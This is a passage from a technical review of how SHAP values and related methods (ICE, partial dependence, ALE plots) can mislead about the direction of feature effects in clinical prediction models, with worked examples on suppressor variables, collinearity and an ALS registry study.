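To explain patient A against patient B, the calculation starts from B's values and switches the features to A's one at a time. To explain B against A, it can switch them back in the reverse order, passing through the same hybrid patients, so each feature's contribution has the same size but the opposite sign. Averaged over all orders, each of A's SHAP values against B is the exact negative of B's against A. If every patient is in both the explained set and the background set, each pair occurs in both directions and each feature's SHAP values sum to zero. Deep SHAP values also cancel, because the multipliers for a pair of patients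 are the same in both directions while the difference between their values changes sign. The log-odds option in Kernel SHAP is an exception because it averages probabilities before converting them to log-odds.

A nonzero average therefore comes from a mismatch between the two sets or from the approximation. For a linear model the mismatch is easy to calculate:

$$\text{average SHAP value of feature } i = w_i\,(\bar{x}_i^{\,\text{explained}}-\bar{x}_i^{\,\text{background}})$$

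If a linear model gives age a weight of 0.03 per year, and the mean age is 60 in the training patients and 58 in the test patients, the average SHAP value for age in the test patients is −0.06. A reader who took its sign as the direction of the effect would wrongly conclude that age lowers the prediction, when each additional year raises it by 0.03.

A balanced background makes this worse. In the earlier example, the average SHAP value for age over the cohort is −0.144, because the cohort's mean age was 61.2 and the balanced background's was 66. A protective feature also gets a negative average, because its weight is negative and the cohort's mean is above the background's, since patients who died have less of it. In such a model, every feature that separates deaths from survivors in the expected way looks protective, only because the cohort has a lower death rate than the background.

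Chakravarthy (2026), in *Cross-cohort generalization limitations in gut microbiome-based Alzheimer's disease classifiers*, cites the formula above as the reason for not using the average. The difference between held-out and training patients is close to sampling noise within one cohort, while between cohorts it reflects how the cohorts differ. For logistic regression, Chakravarthy instead used the sign of the fitted coefficient and counted it as stable only if at least 8 of 10 refits agreed. Chakravarthy did not assign a direction to any feature of the tree-based model.

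Park, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Five‐Year Changes in Nurses’ Compassion Competence and Associated Factors*, tested how reliable the sign of the average SHAP value is. They fitted three kinds of tree model to data on 332 nurses, then refitted each 500 times on four-fifths of the nurses. For four leading features, the sign of the average matched that of the full-sample model in only 39–71% of refits, where chance would give 50%. The sign of the rank correlation matched in 97–100%.

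That second figure does not show whether the direction would hold in other nurses, because the refits shared most of their nurses. The direction was stable even though, on nurses held out of training, all three kinds of model predicted worse on average than guessing the mean for everyone.

### Importance and direction

The average size of the SHAP values, or mean absolute SHAP, is the usual measure of a feature's importance:

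$$I_j=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\phi_{ij}|$$

Here $m$ is the number of explained patients and $\phi_{ij}$ is the SHAP value of feature $j$ for patient $i$. Removing the minus signs also removes the direction, and a feature can be important without having one. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove this with a model of two independent features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, where the distribution of $X_1$ is symmetric:

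$$f=a\,(X_1^2-1)+c\,X_2$$

The model is additive and both parts average zero, so the SHAP values are simply $a(X_1^2-1)$ and $cX_2$. If $a$ is large enough compared with $c$, $X_1$ is the more important feature. The best straight line through the predictions, however, has a slope for $X_1$ proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}[X_1f]=a\,\mathbb{E}[X_1^3-X_1]+c\,\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2]=0$$

because the positive and negative values of $X_1$ cancel. The slope for $X_2$ is $c$. With normally distributed features and $a=c=1$, mean absolute SHAP is 0.97 for $X_1$ and 0.80 for $X_2$, so the feature with no slope ranks first. Blood potassium could behave like $X_1$ in a clinical model, since both low and high levels are dangerous.

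Kim and colleagues propose a table that reports a feature's importance and direction separately. They list the features with the largest mean absolute SHAP values and fit a linear regression of the model's predictions on those features, with every variable standardized. The sign of a feature's coefficient gives its direction, adjusted for the other listed features. If the coefficient's confidence interval includes zero, the table labels the direction ambiguous. The table also reports how much of the variation in the predictions the regression explains, because a feature can have a precisely estimated positive coefficient even when the regression explains very little of that variation.

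Their first experiment tested the idea on artificial data with a known formula. Two features had linear effects, one had a symmetric effect like that of $X_1$, and two acted through an interaction. The others were a proxy correlated with another feature, a redundant mixture and pure noise. In each of 100 runs, they generated 2,500 cases, calculated exact SHAP values for 1,200 of them and built the table. The table gave both linear features the right sign in every run. On average, 55.6% of the features that SHAP ranked highest had no clear direction, and the rank correlation between importance and coefficient size was only 0.464. The table wrongly gave a strong direction to 7.3% of the features that had none.

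The 55.6% figure depends on the experiment's design, in which only two of the eight features had a straight-line effect, so it does not estimate how often this happens in clinical models. The experiment does show that a ranking gives little information about direction, even with exact SHAP values and over a thousand explained cases.

In a random forest that predicts Californian house prices, average household occupancy ranked second by SHAP, but the slope of its fitted line was −0.028, with an interval from −0.122 to 0.066. Latitude ranked third, with a slope of −0.609. Occupancy may have no overall direction in this model. But its standard error was three to eight times those of the other listed features, which suggests that a few unusual districts strongly affected the slope. Such outliers can make a straight-line slope miss a direction that holds for nearly all cases.

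The intervals also treat the model as fixed, so they capture variation from the choice of explained cases but not from retraining the model, which is the larger concern in a small cohort.

Interactions complicate the ranking itself, because a SHAP value contains the feature's own effect plus a share of each interaction it takes part in. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) notes that these parts can cancel before the averaging. In the four-patient table, $x_1$'s own effect has size 0.25 for each patient and its share of the interaction has size 0.375. They partly cancel in two patients, giving a SHAP value of size 0.125, and add up to 0.625 in the other two.

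### What a rank correlation hides

Spearman's rank correlation ranks patients by age and by their SHAP value for age, then measures how well the two rankings match, on a scale from −1 to +1. In a linear model it is exactly +1 or −1, with the sign of the weight, whatever the background set. That makes it the best of the three numbers for direction. Park and colleagues use its sign, and treat any correlation between −0.10 and 0.10 as showing no consistent direction.

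That cut-off is too lenient for very small cohorts. If a feature had no relationship with its SHAP values, the correlation would fall outside this range by chance about 7% of the time with 332 people but about 44% of the time with 60.

A correlation near zero can also hide a strong pattern. In the shingles study, the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes (two types of white blood cell) ranked second in importance, but the correlation between the ratio and its SHAP values was 0.0097 because the dependence plot was U-shaped. Calcium's plot was also U-shaped, but its correlation was 0.112, so the cut-off would label its effect positive.

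Rank correlation ignores the size of an effect, which matters when a feature acts through a threshold. Suppose patients are spread evenly across the range of a laboratory value. Its SHAP value rises from 0.04 to 0.06 over the lowest 90% of patients and drops to −0.45 in the top 10%. The rank correlation is +0.46, because most patients are in the part that rises. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation, which takes size into account, is −0.49. Both are correct, so a paper could report either direction. It would be more useful to report that very high values lower the prediction sharply and that other differences hardly matter.

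A single number for the whole cohort can also hide opposite effects in subgroups. Kang and colleagues split their patients into thirds by lymphocyte count. The correlation between the neutrophil ratio and its SHAP values was −0.259 in the lowest third and +0.592 in the highest. They interpret this as the immune background changing the meaning of inflammation. The reversal may instead be a quirk of the fitted model. The AUC was 0.919 on the full data with missing values imputed, but 0.657 when they repeated the analysis on the 415 patients with complete data.

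### Disagreement over the beeswarm

Many clinical researchers treat the beeswarm as a direct display of direction. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (Chunta, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) uses it to show the direction of each feature's effect on the predicted probability, as does *Development and validation of a machine learning-based diagnostic model* for coronary disease. Other papers make claims that go beyond the model's predictions. *Glial biomarkers improve classification of cognitive impairment* calls a negative SHAP value protective. *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data*, a review that includes guidelines, says the dependence plot shows the relationship between the feature and the outcome, but the plot shows only how the feature relates to its SHAP values.

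Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend partial dependence plots instead of SHAP for general relationships. These plots set a feature to the same value for every patient, average the predictions and repeat this across a range of values. But the review also says that a beeswarm plot can show the direction of each variable's effect. The two statements are compatible if the beeswarm is for a first look and the partial dependence plot is for supporting a claim about direction, but the review doesn't make that distinction.

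Joachim, Sparks and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the methodological suitability of partial dependence plots and Shapley additive explanations*, also prefer partial dependence for statements about populations. They trained a random forest on records from 517,826 hip and knee replacements to predict complications. For each of the 20 features, they compared the partial dependence trend with the sign of the rank correlation in 5,000 test patients. They agreed for 18 features, and the other two had little importance. One of the 18 was a measure of long-term blood sugar with a correlation of only −0.048, which Park and colleagues would not have counted as a direction.

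So for a large cohort and a model with mostly steady effects, the rank correlation usually gives the same direction as partial dependence. The main advantage of partial dependence in that study was that it showed thresholds, such as the rise in predicted risk when an operation lasts more than about 120 minutes. Agreement between the two methods doesn't show that the model is right. In both, predicted risk fell as diabetes became more severe, which is implausible for real patients.

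This result may not hold for a network trained on 200 patients. Padmanabhan and colleagues themselves advise against partial dependence plots when the dataset is small, the features are strongly correlated or the interactions are strong. A small clinical study often has all three problems.

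## Checking the direction against the model itself

Claim (b), that the prediction rises as the feature rises, concerns only the model, so an analyst can test it by running the model. Many clinical papers infer it from the sign of the SHAP values instead. For example, *Forecasting adverse surgical events using self-supervised transfer learning for physiological signals* states that a positive attribution "means that the feature generally increases the output of the model".

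Even in a model with two features, the sign of a SHAP value can differ from the direction of the feature's effect. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) uses $g=x_1-x_2^2$ and a person with $x_1=16$ and $x_2=4$. At that point the slope of the prediction in $x_2$ is −8, so a small increase in $x_2$ lowers the prediction. The SHAP value of $x_2$ for this same person and model depends on the background set. If $x_2$ is spread evenly from 2 to 5 in that set, the mean of $x_2^2$ is 13 and the SHAP value is 13 − 16 = −3. If it is spread evenly from 2 to 8, the mean is 28 and the SHAP value is 28 − 16 = +12.

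### Opposite models with the same SHAP value

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. They ask whether someone who sees only a feature's attribution for one patient can tell how the prediction changes when that feature moves a short distance $\delta$ to either side of the patient's value. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

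- Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy: the attributions and the baseline sum to the prediction.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, $f(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_j)$, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the whole model.

Linearity is a condition on additive models, including curved ones. SHAP with marginal filling has both properties, as does integrated gradients, the method that expected gradients average over many background patients. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP but did not prove one.

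The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary continuously around the patient's value, and at least one training patient in the background set lies further than $\delta$ from that value. Second, the class of models includes functions that behave as the user suspects near the patient and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks with ReLU units, which output $\max(0,\text{input})$, meet this second assumption because every ReLU network is a continuous function made of straight pieces, and a large enough one can reproduce any such function exactly.

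A small example shows how the proof works. A laboratory value is the only feature, the patient's value is 4, and the background set has four patients with values 3, 5, 7 and 7. Two ReLU networks give these log-odds:

| Laboratory value | 3 | 4 (the patient) | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1 | 0 | +1 | −2 |
| Model B | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Between 3 and 5, model A's prediction rises with the laboratory value and model B's falls. Both models have a baseline of −1 and predict 0 for the patient, so the SHAP value is +1 in both. Both models are simple. Model A, for example, is $\max(0,x)-2.5\max(0,x-5)-4$, which takes two hidden units and has a slope no steeper than 1.5 per unit.

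Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general case in the same way. They fix the function near the patient and attach a straight line on each side, with a slope they can choose. Linearity lets them consider this feature alone, and completeness then makes its attribution equal to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction over the background set. Some background patients lie on the attached lines, so changing a line's slope can give that average any value. Therefore, for any local behaviour and any attribution, some model has both.

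They express the result as a hypothesis test. A rule looks at the attribution and decides between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Its specificity is its lowest probability of answering correctly over all the models that rise, and its sensitivity is the lowest over all those that fall. The theorem is

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "falling" scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. No rule based on the attribution can improve on this trade-off, even if it also uses the patient's value and the background set, because all of these inputs are the same for models A and B.

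The same construction can give a SHAP value of zero to a feature that matters. If model A predicted 0 instead of −2 at a laboratory value of 7, its baseline and the patient's SHAP value would both be 0, but the prediction would still rise between 3 and 5. Bilodeau and colleagues use this point to criticise Trial Pathfinder, a 2021 study of lung cancer trials. Its researchers calculated how the hazard ratio (the death rate on one treatment relative to another) changed under different combinations of eligibility criteria, and gave each criterion a Shapley value. They concluded that criteria with values close to zero had no effect on the hazard ratio.

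The theorem does not cover this case, because a trial either applies a criterion or does not, and the theorem needs a feature that can take more than a few values. But the inference is still unsafe, because a criterion that raises the hazard ratio in some combinations and lowers it in others can also have a Shapley value near zero. The study had better evidence for its practical conclusion, because it directly checked the combination of criteria that matters. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment in clinical trials* reports that the data-driven criteria more than doubled the pool of eligible patients, while the hazard ratio changed by only 0.05 on average.

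### Worst cases and ordinary cases

One objection is that the theorem describes a worst case, since it shows that misleading models exist but not that training produces them. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that ordinary statistical tests must also hold for every model the hypothesis allows. They also give two results on how often the sign misleads in less extreme cases.

The first uses the family $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and the patient at $x=1$. Take $n=2$ and a background set in which $x$ has mean 0 and mean square 0.6. The SHAP value and the slope at the patient are

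$$\phi=(a-1)-0.6a=0.4a-1\qquad f'(1)=2a-1$$

The slope is positive when $a$ is above 0.5, but the SHAP value is positive only when $a$ is above 2.5, so the signs disagree in the roughly 30% of draws that fall between these values. When $a=1$, for example, the slope is +1 but the SHAP value is −0.6, because the patient's prediction is 0 and the background average is 0.6. The average is higher because background patients with negative $x$ have high predictions. Reading the sign together with the feature's value doesn't help, because this patient is above the mean and has a negative SHAP value, which wrongly suggests that the prediction falls as the feature increases.

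For the whole family, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the signs disagree in 25% to 50% of draws if the background mean of $x^n$ is between 0.5 and 1. Their proof also assumes that the mean of $x$ is zero, although they omit this condition from the statement of the result. If the mean is instead 0.7 and the mean square is still 0.6, the SHAP value is $0.4a-0.3$ and the signs disagree in only about 8% of draws. The 25% figure is therefore not a general error rate, and the sign is more reliable in this example when the patient is close to the bulk of the background set.

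The second result comes from trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets (wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in bacteria and the age of abalone) and three standard image collections. For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 random test examples. Most of the networks had accuracies between 80% and 100% on the seven classification tasks.

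They set two tasks. In the recourse task, the user must say whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. To find the right answer, they made 20 copies of the example with the feature spread over 10% of its range on either side, and compared the average output of the upper and lower halves. In the spurious-feature task, the user must say whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. The output counted as sensitive if moving the feature changed it more than 80% of comparable changes did. In both tasks, the user compared the attribution with a threshold, ignoring the attribution's sign in the second task. They tried 40 thresholds.

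SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, three simpler local methods sometimes did much better: the gradient (the slope of the output at the example), SmoothGrad, which averages slopes at nearby points, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's predictions near the example. On images, all the methods were close to random guessing. Integrated gradients generally did worse when the reference set every feature to its average than when it set every feature to its minimum.

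The recourse result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it appears, because SHAP would have failed even on a perfectly linear network. Roughly half of such a network's SHAP values for a feature are positive whatever the sign of the weight, so a rule that uses only the attribution must do badly. The gradient is the weight itself, so it always gives the right answer. A beeswarm plot also shows whether each patient's value is high or low, but the experiment didn't test SHAP values read together with that information. This objection is weaker for the spurious-feature task, because larger weights in a linear network tend to give larger SHAP values.

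The test is also very local. The claim that older patients have higher predicted risk is about age differences of decades, and the slope at one patient's exact age may not settle it. None of the datasets was a clinical cohort, but one result still applies to clinical models. A network can be accurate even when the sign of a SHAP value alone gives almost no information about the effect of a small change in the feature.

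### When the sign can be trusted

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, ask how simple a model must be for an explanation to be informative. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some patterns of predictions for other cases that the explained case's prediction alone would allow. Exact SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size but become informative when tree depth is limited enough. The negative result also holds for any finite number of explained cases, so plotting more cases does not solve the problem unless the model is simple.

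Limiting how steep a network can be is not enough, because Bilodeau and colleagues' proof also holds for networks with gentle slopes. Three stronger restrictions help.

In a linear model, the sign of a feature's SHAP value gives the direction of its effect once the reader knows whether the patient's value is above or below the background mean. In an additive model, a single sign can mislead, as the quadratic family shows, since those models have one feature and are therefore additive. But the difference between two patients' SHAP values for a feature is exactly how much the prediction would change if one patient's value replaced the other's. The dependence plot for $x^2-x$ would show the prediction falling and then rising, and a reader could see which part applied to the patient at 1.

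A model is monotone in a feature if raising that feature never lowers the prediction, whatever the other features are. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (2023) proves that raising such a feature never lowers its Shapley value when the calculation uses a single reference case. Averaging over a background set preserves this property, so marginal SHAP has it too.

A feature's integrated gradient can fall as the feature rises, even if the model's prediction never falls. Suppose a model predicts the smaller of two features, the reference patient is at (0,0), and the patient being explained has $x_2=1$. As $x_1$ rises from 0.9 to 1.1, its SHAP value rises from 0.45 to 0.5, but its integrated gradient falls from 0.9 to 0. Gradient-based versions of SHAP therefore don't guarantee that a feature's attribution will change in the same direction as the prediction, even in a monotone network.

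An analyst can make a network monotone in a feature by allowing only non-negative weights on every path from that feature to the output. This fixes the direction before training, so the feature's SHAP plot is not evidence that the data support that direction.

### Varying the feature and recording the predictions

For any other network, the analyst can check the direction by changing the feature and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that adding runs can make this approach as reliable as desired, if there is a limit on how steep the model is. Testing ten features together can take about 20,000 runs, but testing one feature at a time takes little computation. Trying 20 values of each of 16 features in 300 patients takes 96,000 runs, compared with nearly 20 million for the exact SHAP values of one patient.

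*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) turned this idea into a plot of individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. Each curve shows how the model's prediction for one patient changes as the chosen feature moves through its range and the other features stay fixed. If the model has no interactions involving the feature, the curves are parallel. If some rise and others fall, the feature's effect has no single direction. Starting all the curves from zero at the feature's lowest value makes these differences easier to see.

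In the earlier model $x_1+x_2-1.5x_1x_2$, the dependence plot for $x_1$ showed a clear rise, although increasing $x_1$ lowered the prediction for some patients. In the ICE curves, the prediction rises by 1 for each patient without $x_2$ and falls by 0.5 for each patient with it.

A partial dependence plot is the average of the ICE curves, so it can be flat when the individual curves are not. For example, Goldstein and colleagues used data from 156 patients in a depression trial, who received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. They trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict each patient's score on a depression scale after 15 weeks. On average, switching the treatment made no difference to the prediction. For individual patients, it changed the predicted score by −3 to +3 points, a clinically important range. The model generally predicted better results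 from therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

ICE curves describe the fitted model, and a flexible model can fit interactions that aren't real. To check for this, Goldstein and colleagues simulated outcomes with no interaction between the feature and the other features, refitted the model and drew its curves. They did this 19 times, then mixed in the real plot to see whether it stood out. In the depression trial it did, which corresponds to p = 0.05. They repeated the test on a small neural network that predicted the quality of 5,000 white wines. Its curves for pH rose for high-alcohol wines and mostly fell for low-alcohol ones, but the real plot was hard to tell from some of the simulated ones. The network could therefore have produced much of that pattern without any true interaction.

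The wine network also shows the method's main weakness. For many weak wines, the curves turned upwards at high pH, where the data contained no weak wines. Changing one feature while holding the rest fixed can create impossible cases, as marginal filling does in SHAP. Goldstein and colleagues suggest marking each patient's real value on their curve, so that readers can see how far the rest of the curve is from anything observed.

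Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, tested how much this can distort partial dependence plots. The simulated data had 200 cases, a typical size for a clinical cohort, and two features that were almost equal. The outcome was $x_1+x_2^2$ plus noise. Apley trained a neural network with ten hidden units and repeated the procedure 50 times with new data. The networks were nearly as accurate as the noise allowed, but many of the plots were too inaccurate to be useful, because the average prediction at $x_1=0.3$ included predictions for cases with $x_1=0.3$ and $x_2=0.9$, which were nothing like the training data.

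Apley's alternative, accumulated local effects (ALE), moves each case only a short distance. It divides the feature's range into intervals, usually with equal numbers of patients, and calculates

$$\text{ALE}(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{k(x)}\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in N_k}\big[f(z_k,\,x_{i,\text{rest}})-f(z_{k-1},\,x_{i,\text{rest}})\big]-c$$

Here $N_k$ is the set of $n_k$ patients whose value lies in interval $k$, from $z_{k-1}$ to $z_k$; $x_{i,\text{rest}}$ is patient $i$'s other features; $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$; and $c$ is a constant that makes the average zero. For blood pressure between 120 and 130, for example, the software takes only the patients in that range, sets their pressure to 120 and then to 130, and averages the change in the prediction. It then adds up these averages from the lowest interval to the highest. In all 50 of Apley's repetitions, the ALE plots were close to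 the true effects.

The method runs the model only twice per patient for each feature, regardless of the number of intervals. In a small cohort, it is limited by the number of patients in each interval. With 60 patients and ten intervals, each step averages over six people. Using fewer intervals makes the averages steadier but moves patients' feature values further from their real ones.

ALE is still an average, so it can hide opposite effects, as partial dependence does. Apley gives the example $f=x_1x_2$, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Partial dependence for $x_1$ is flat, and ALE is the curve $\rho(x_1^2-1)$. Apley considers it unclear which is more meaningful and advises against interpreting either without looking at the interaction.

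For a small clinical network, it therefore makes sense to use both kinds of plot. ALE gives the average direction without moving patients far from the data, and ICE curves, drawn only over values plausible for each patient, show how many patients follow it. Readers can check a statement such as "The predicted risk rose with blood loss in 52 of 60 patients." A result with no clear direction is also worth reporting, and Kim and colleagues likewise treat an ambiguous direction in their table as information about the model rather than a failure of the method.

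### Explanation cards

In October 2026, Günther and colleagues proposed a way to put this test on the SHAP plot itself. Their "explanation card" is a page that accompanies a SHAP explanation and lists the conclusions that the model's behaviour supports. They built an example for a doctor who uses the heart disease model described earlier.

The card starts with the patient's prediction and the 50 most similar patients, whose range of values defines a local region. For each feature, it shows a dependence plot of these patients' SHAP values. The software then varies the feature within the region for every patient and shifts each ICE curve so that it passes through that patient's dot:

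$$c_i(x)=f(x,\,x_{i,\text{rest}})-f(x_i)+\phi(x_i)$$

Two dotted lines show the highest and lowest of these curves at each value of the feature. If the lines are close together, the SHAP plot is a fair guide to how the prediction changes with the feature. If they are far apart, the card includes a warning to the doctor that the plot does not reflect the model's behaviour.

For one patient in their tests, the lines for age were close together and followed the SHAP values. For the patient whose SHAP values rose with age while the prediction fell, the lines were far apart. In a random forest with trees of unlimited depth, even neighbours of almost the same age had SHAP values for age with different signs.

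They also prove that dependence plots with little vertical scatter are some evidence that the model is additive. Suppose the model has $d$ features and, among patients with the same value of a feature, the variance of its SHAP values is on average at most $\varepsilon$. If this holds for every feature, not only the one in the claim, the model differs from an additive one by a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. This bound is loose for typical clinical networks. With 16 features and a standard deviation of 0.02 in each plot, the root-mean-square error could be as large as 16 × 0.02 = 0.32, which is larger in magnitude than the SHAP value of −0.22 for age in their first example.

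The cards have not yet been tested with users. Günther and colleagues tried them only on tree-based models and do not say how wide a gap is too wide. The dotted lines mark the extremes among the 50 neighbours, so a new patient could fall outside them. In a small cohort, the neighbours may not be very similar. In a cohort of 100 patients, the local region covers half the cohort, and an analyst would have to choose between using fewer neighbours, which makes the lines less trustworthy, and accepting a region too broad to be called local.

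## Checking the direction against the patients' data

A network's prediction can fall as a feature rises, and SHAP values, ICE curves and ALE plots can all show this fall, while the feature has no association with the outcome among the patients. The outcome may even become more common as the feature rises. This can happen in a well-trained network, because a good model uses some features for the information they carry about the outcome and others because they help it interpret the first kind correctly. The sign of a SHAP value doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

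### Suppressor variables

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2022) describes a disease marker whose normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. Suppose the marker averages 4 in healthy women and 6 in healthy men, and the disease adds 3. A value of 7 is then typical of a sick woman but close to normal for a man. At that value, an accurate model gives a man a lower risk than a woman, so being male gets a negative SHAP value, and a reader may conclude that being male protects against the disease. Sex is a suppressor variable here because it improves the prediction only by removing irrelevant variation from the marker.

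Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what SHAP and other methods do in the simplest such case. Half the patients have the disease ($z=1$) and half do not ($z=-1$). The two features are

$$x_1=z+\eta_1,\qquad x_2=\eta_2$$

where $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are normally distributed noise with variances $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ and correlation $c$. Only $x_1$ contains the disease signal. The distribution of $x_2$ is identical in sick and healthy patients, but $x_2$ reveals part of the noise in $x_1$. The best possible classifier is a weighted sum, with weights scaled so that their squares add to 1:

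$$w_1=\alpha,\qquad w_2=-\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2},\qquad \alpha=\left(1+\Big(\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\Big)^2\right)^{-1/2}$$

One of their settings is $c=0.8$, $s_1^2=0.8$ and $s_2^2=0.5$. Then $c\,s_1/s_2=1.012$, which gives weights of 0.703 for the informative feature and −0.711 for the suppressor. The suppressor carries no information by itself, yet its weight is slightly larger in absolute value. Including it improves prediction: the best classifier using $x_1$ alone is right for 87% of patients, and the best one using both features is right for 97%. A neural network trained on enough of these patients would come close to the same function, since no other function predicts better.

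Both features average zero, so the marginal SHAP values are $0.703\,x_1$ and $-0.711\,x_2$. The dependence plot for $x_2$ is a straight falling line with a rank correlation of −1, and partial dependence, ICE and ALE all give the same slope. The prediction falls as $x_2$ rises, so claim (b) is true. Claim (c) is false because patients with high $x_2$ have the disease just as often as patients with low $x_2$.

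Conditional SHAP, which fills in absent features with values that are likely given the known ones, does not solve the problem. Its value for the suppressor is

$$\phi_2=\frac{\alpha c^2}{2}\,h(x_1)-\frac{\alpha c\,s_1}{2s_2}\,x_2=0.225\,h(x_1)-0.356\,x_2$$

The term $h(x_1)$ is the best estimate of the noise in $x_1$ from $x_1$ alone, and here equals $x_1-\tanh(x_1/0.8)$. The slope in $x_2$ is half the marginal one, and the formula now also depends on $x_1$. For two patients who both have $x_2=0.3$, the SHAP value of $x_2$ is −0.09 if $x_1=-0.5$ and +0.12 if $x_1=2$. Across the population, the correlation between $x_2$ and its conditional SHAP values is still about −0.81, so a beeswarm plot would show a clear negative direction for a variable that is unrelated to the disease.

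Researchers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional Shapley values. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal ones mislead when features are strongly dependent. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, calls the conditional approach causally unsound and prefers the marginal one. The dispute matters less for a claim about patients, because both versions give the suppressor a direction.

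Real suppressors are rarely perfectly unrelated to the outcome. Wilming and colleagues consider a version in which $x_2$ contains a small part of the signal, $x_2=\varepsilon z+\eta_2$. With the same noise, the best classifier's weight for $x_2$ in log-odds depends on $\varepsilon$ as follows:

| $\varepsilon$ | AUC of $x_2$ on its own | Weight of $x_2$ in the best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −7.03 |
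| 0.3 | 0.73 | −3.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | +1.86 |

In the middle row, higher values of $x_2$ are clearly associated with disease, yet the model lowers its prediction as $x_2$ rises. At a given value of $x_1$, a high $x_2$ suggests that noise inflated $x_1$, and this outweighs the weak disease signal in $x_2$. The model's weight on $x_2$ is positive only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.63.

*cc-Shapley* gives a clinical example of this reversal. In a simulated diabetes dataset, diabetes is more common among people with a high body mass index (BMI). But when blood glucose and average blood sugar are included in the calculation, the Shapley values for BMI suggest the opposite, because a high BMI is another possible explanation for high sugar readings. The calculation uses conditional expectations of the outcome itself, so even a perfect model would not prevent the reversal.

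### Collinear features and the ALS registry study

A suppressor reverses a sign even in the best possible model. Collinearity, a strong correlation between features, can also reverse one by chance, especially in small cohorts. Suppose two standardized features have a correlation of 0.9, and each raises a continuous outcome by 0.15 when the other is fixed, with a residual standard deviation of 1. In a linear regression on 100 patients, each coefficient has a standard error of 0.23 and is negative about 26% of the time. Both are almost never negative at once, so one of them has the wrong sign in about half of such cohorts. If only one of the features is included in the regression, its expected slope is 0.285 with a standard error of 0.10, and its sign is wrong in about one in 450 cohorts.

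Guazzo, Atzeni and colleagues (2024) found reversed signs in a much larger dataset in *Predicting clinical events characterizing the progression of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. They used data on 2,100 patients from registries in Italy and Portugal, 1,058 of whom died within two years of their first visit. They trained a logistic regression and a multilayer perceptron, a standard neural network, to predict those deaths. On 315 test patients, the AUCs were 0.79 and 0.82, respectively.

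Many inputs came from the ALSFRS-R, a rating scale on which higher scores mean better function. For each body region, the models received the score at the first visit, the highest and lowest scores over the next six months, and the rate of change. Patients with higher scores are known to live longer. Yet the logistic regression had positive coefficients, meaning a higher predicted risk of death, for the first leg score, another leg score and the lowest breathing score. Guazzo and colleagues attribute this to collinearity. Their correlation matrix showed clusters of related scores, where one coefficient can be too high if another offsets it. The predictions remain good, but the signs of the individual coefficients lose their clinical meaning.

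They then computed SHAP values for the test patients, using 500 random training patients as the background set. For the network, higher minimum scores lowered the predicted risk and onset in the muscles of speech and swallowing raised it, both as clinicians would expect. For the logistic regression, they report that only one reversal remained among the ten leading features, the first leg score. They conclude that SHAP represented the regression more faithfully than its coefficients did.

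That cannot be right if the SHAP values were marginal. In a linear model, a feature's marginal SHAP value must rise with the feature if its coefficient is positive and fall if it is negative, whatever the background set. Explaining probabilities instead of log-odds makes this relationship nonlinear but can't reverse it, because the predicted probability also rises or falls consistently with each feature.

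The most likely explanation is that the two plots show different features. Guazzo and colleagues rescaled every input to between 0 and 1, then plotted the ten features with the largest coefficients and the ten with the largest SHAP values. SHAP values depend on how much a feature varies as well as on its coefficient. The SOD1 gene mutation had one of the ten largest coefficients, but only 1.4% of the patients carry it. Its mean absolute SHAP value would be about 0.028 times its coefficient, compared with 0.5 times for a yes-or-no feature that half the patients have. The lowest breathing score also varied little, with a mean of 10.8 and a standard deviation of 1.9 on a 12-point scale. Its reversed coefficient may have dropped out of the top ten while remaining in the model.

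Guazzo and colleagues appear not to have used a correlation-adjusted version of SHAP, which could also have changed the signs. They describe replacing each value with values from randomly chosen background patients, which is the marginal method. La Cava, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models*, computed SHAP values for a logistic regression with and without this adjustment. Without it, the leading features included some with no obvious link to the condition, such as the lowest HDL cholesterol. The adjusted list was closer to clinical intuition.

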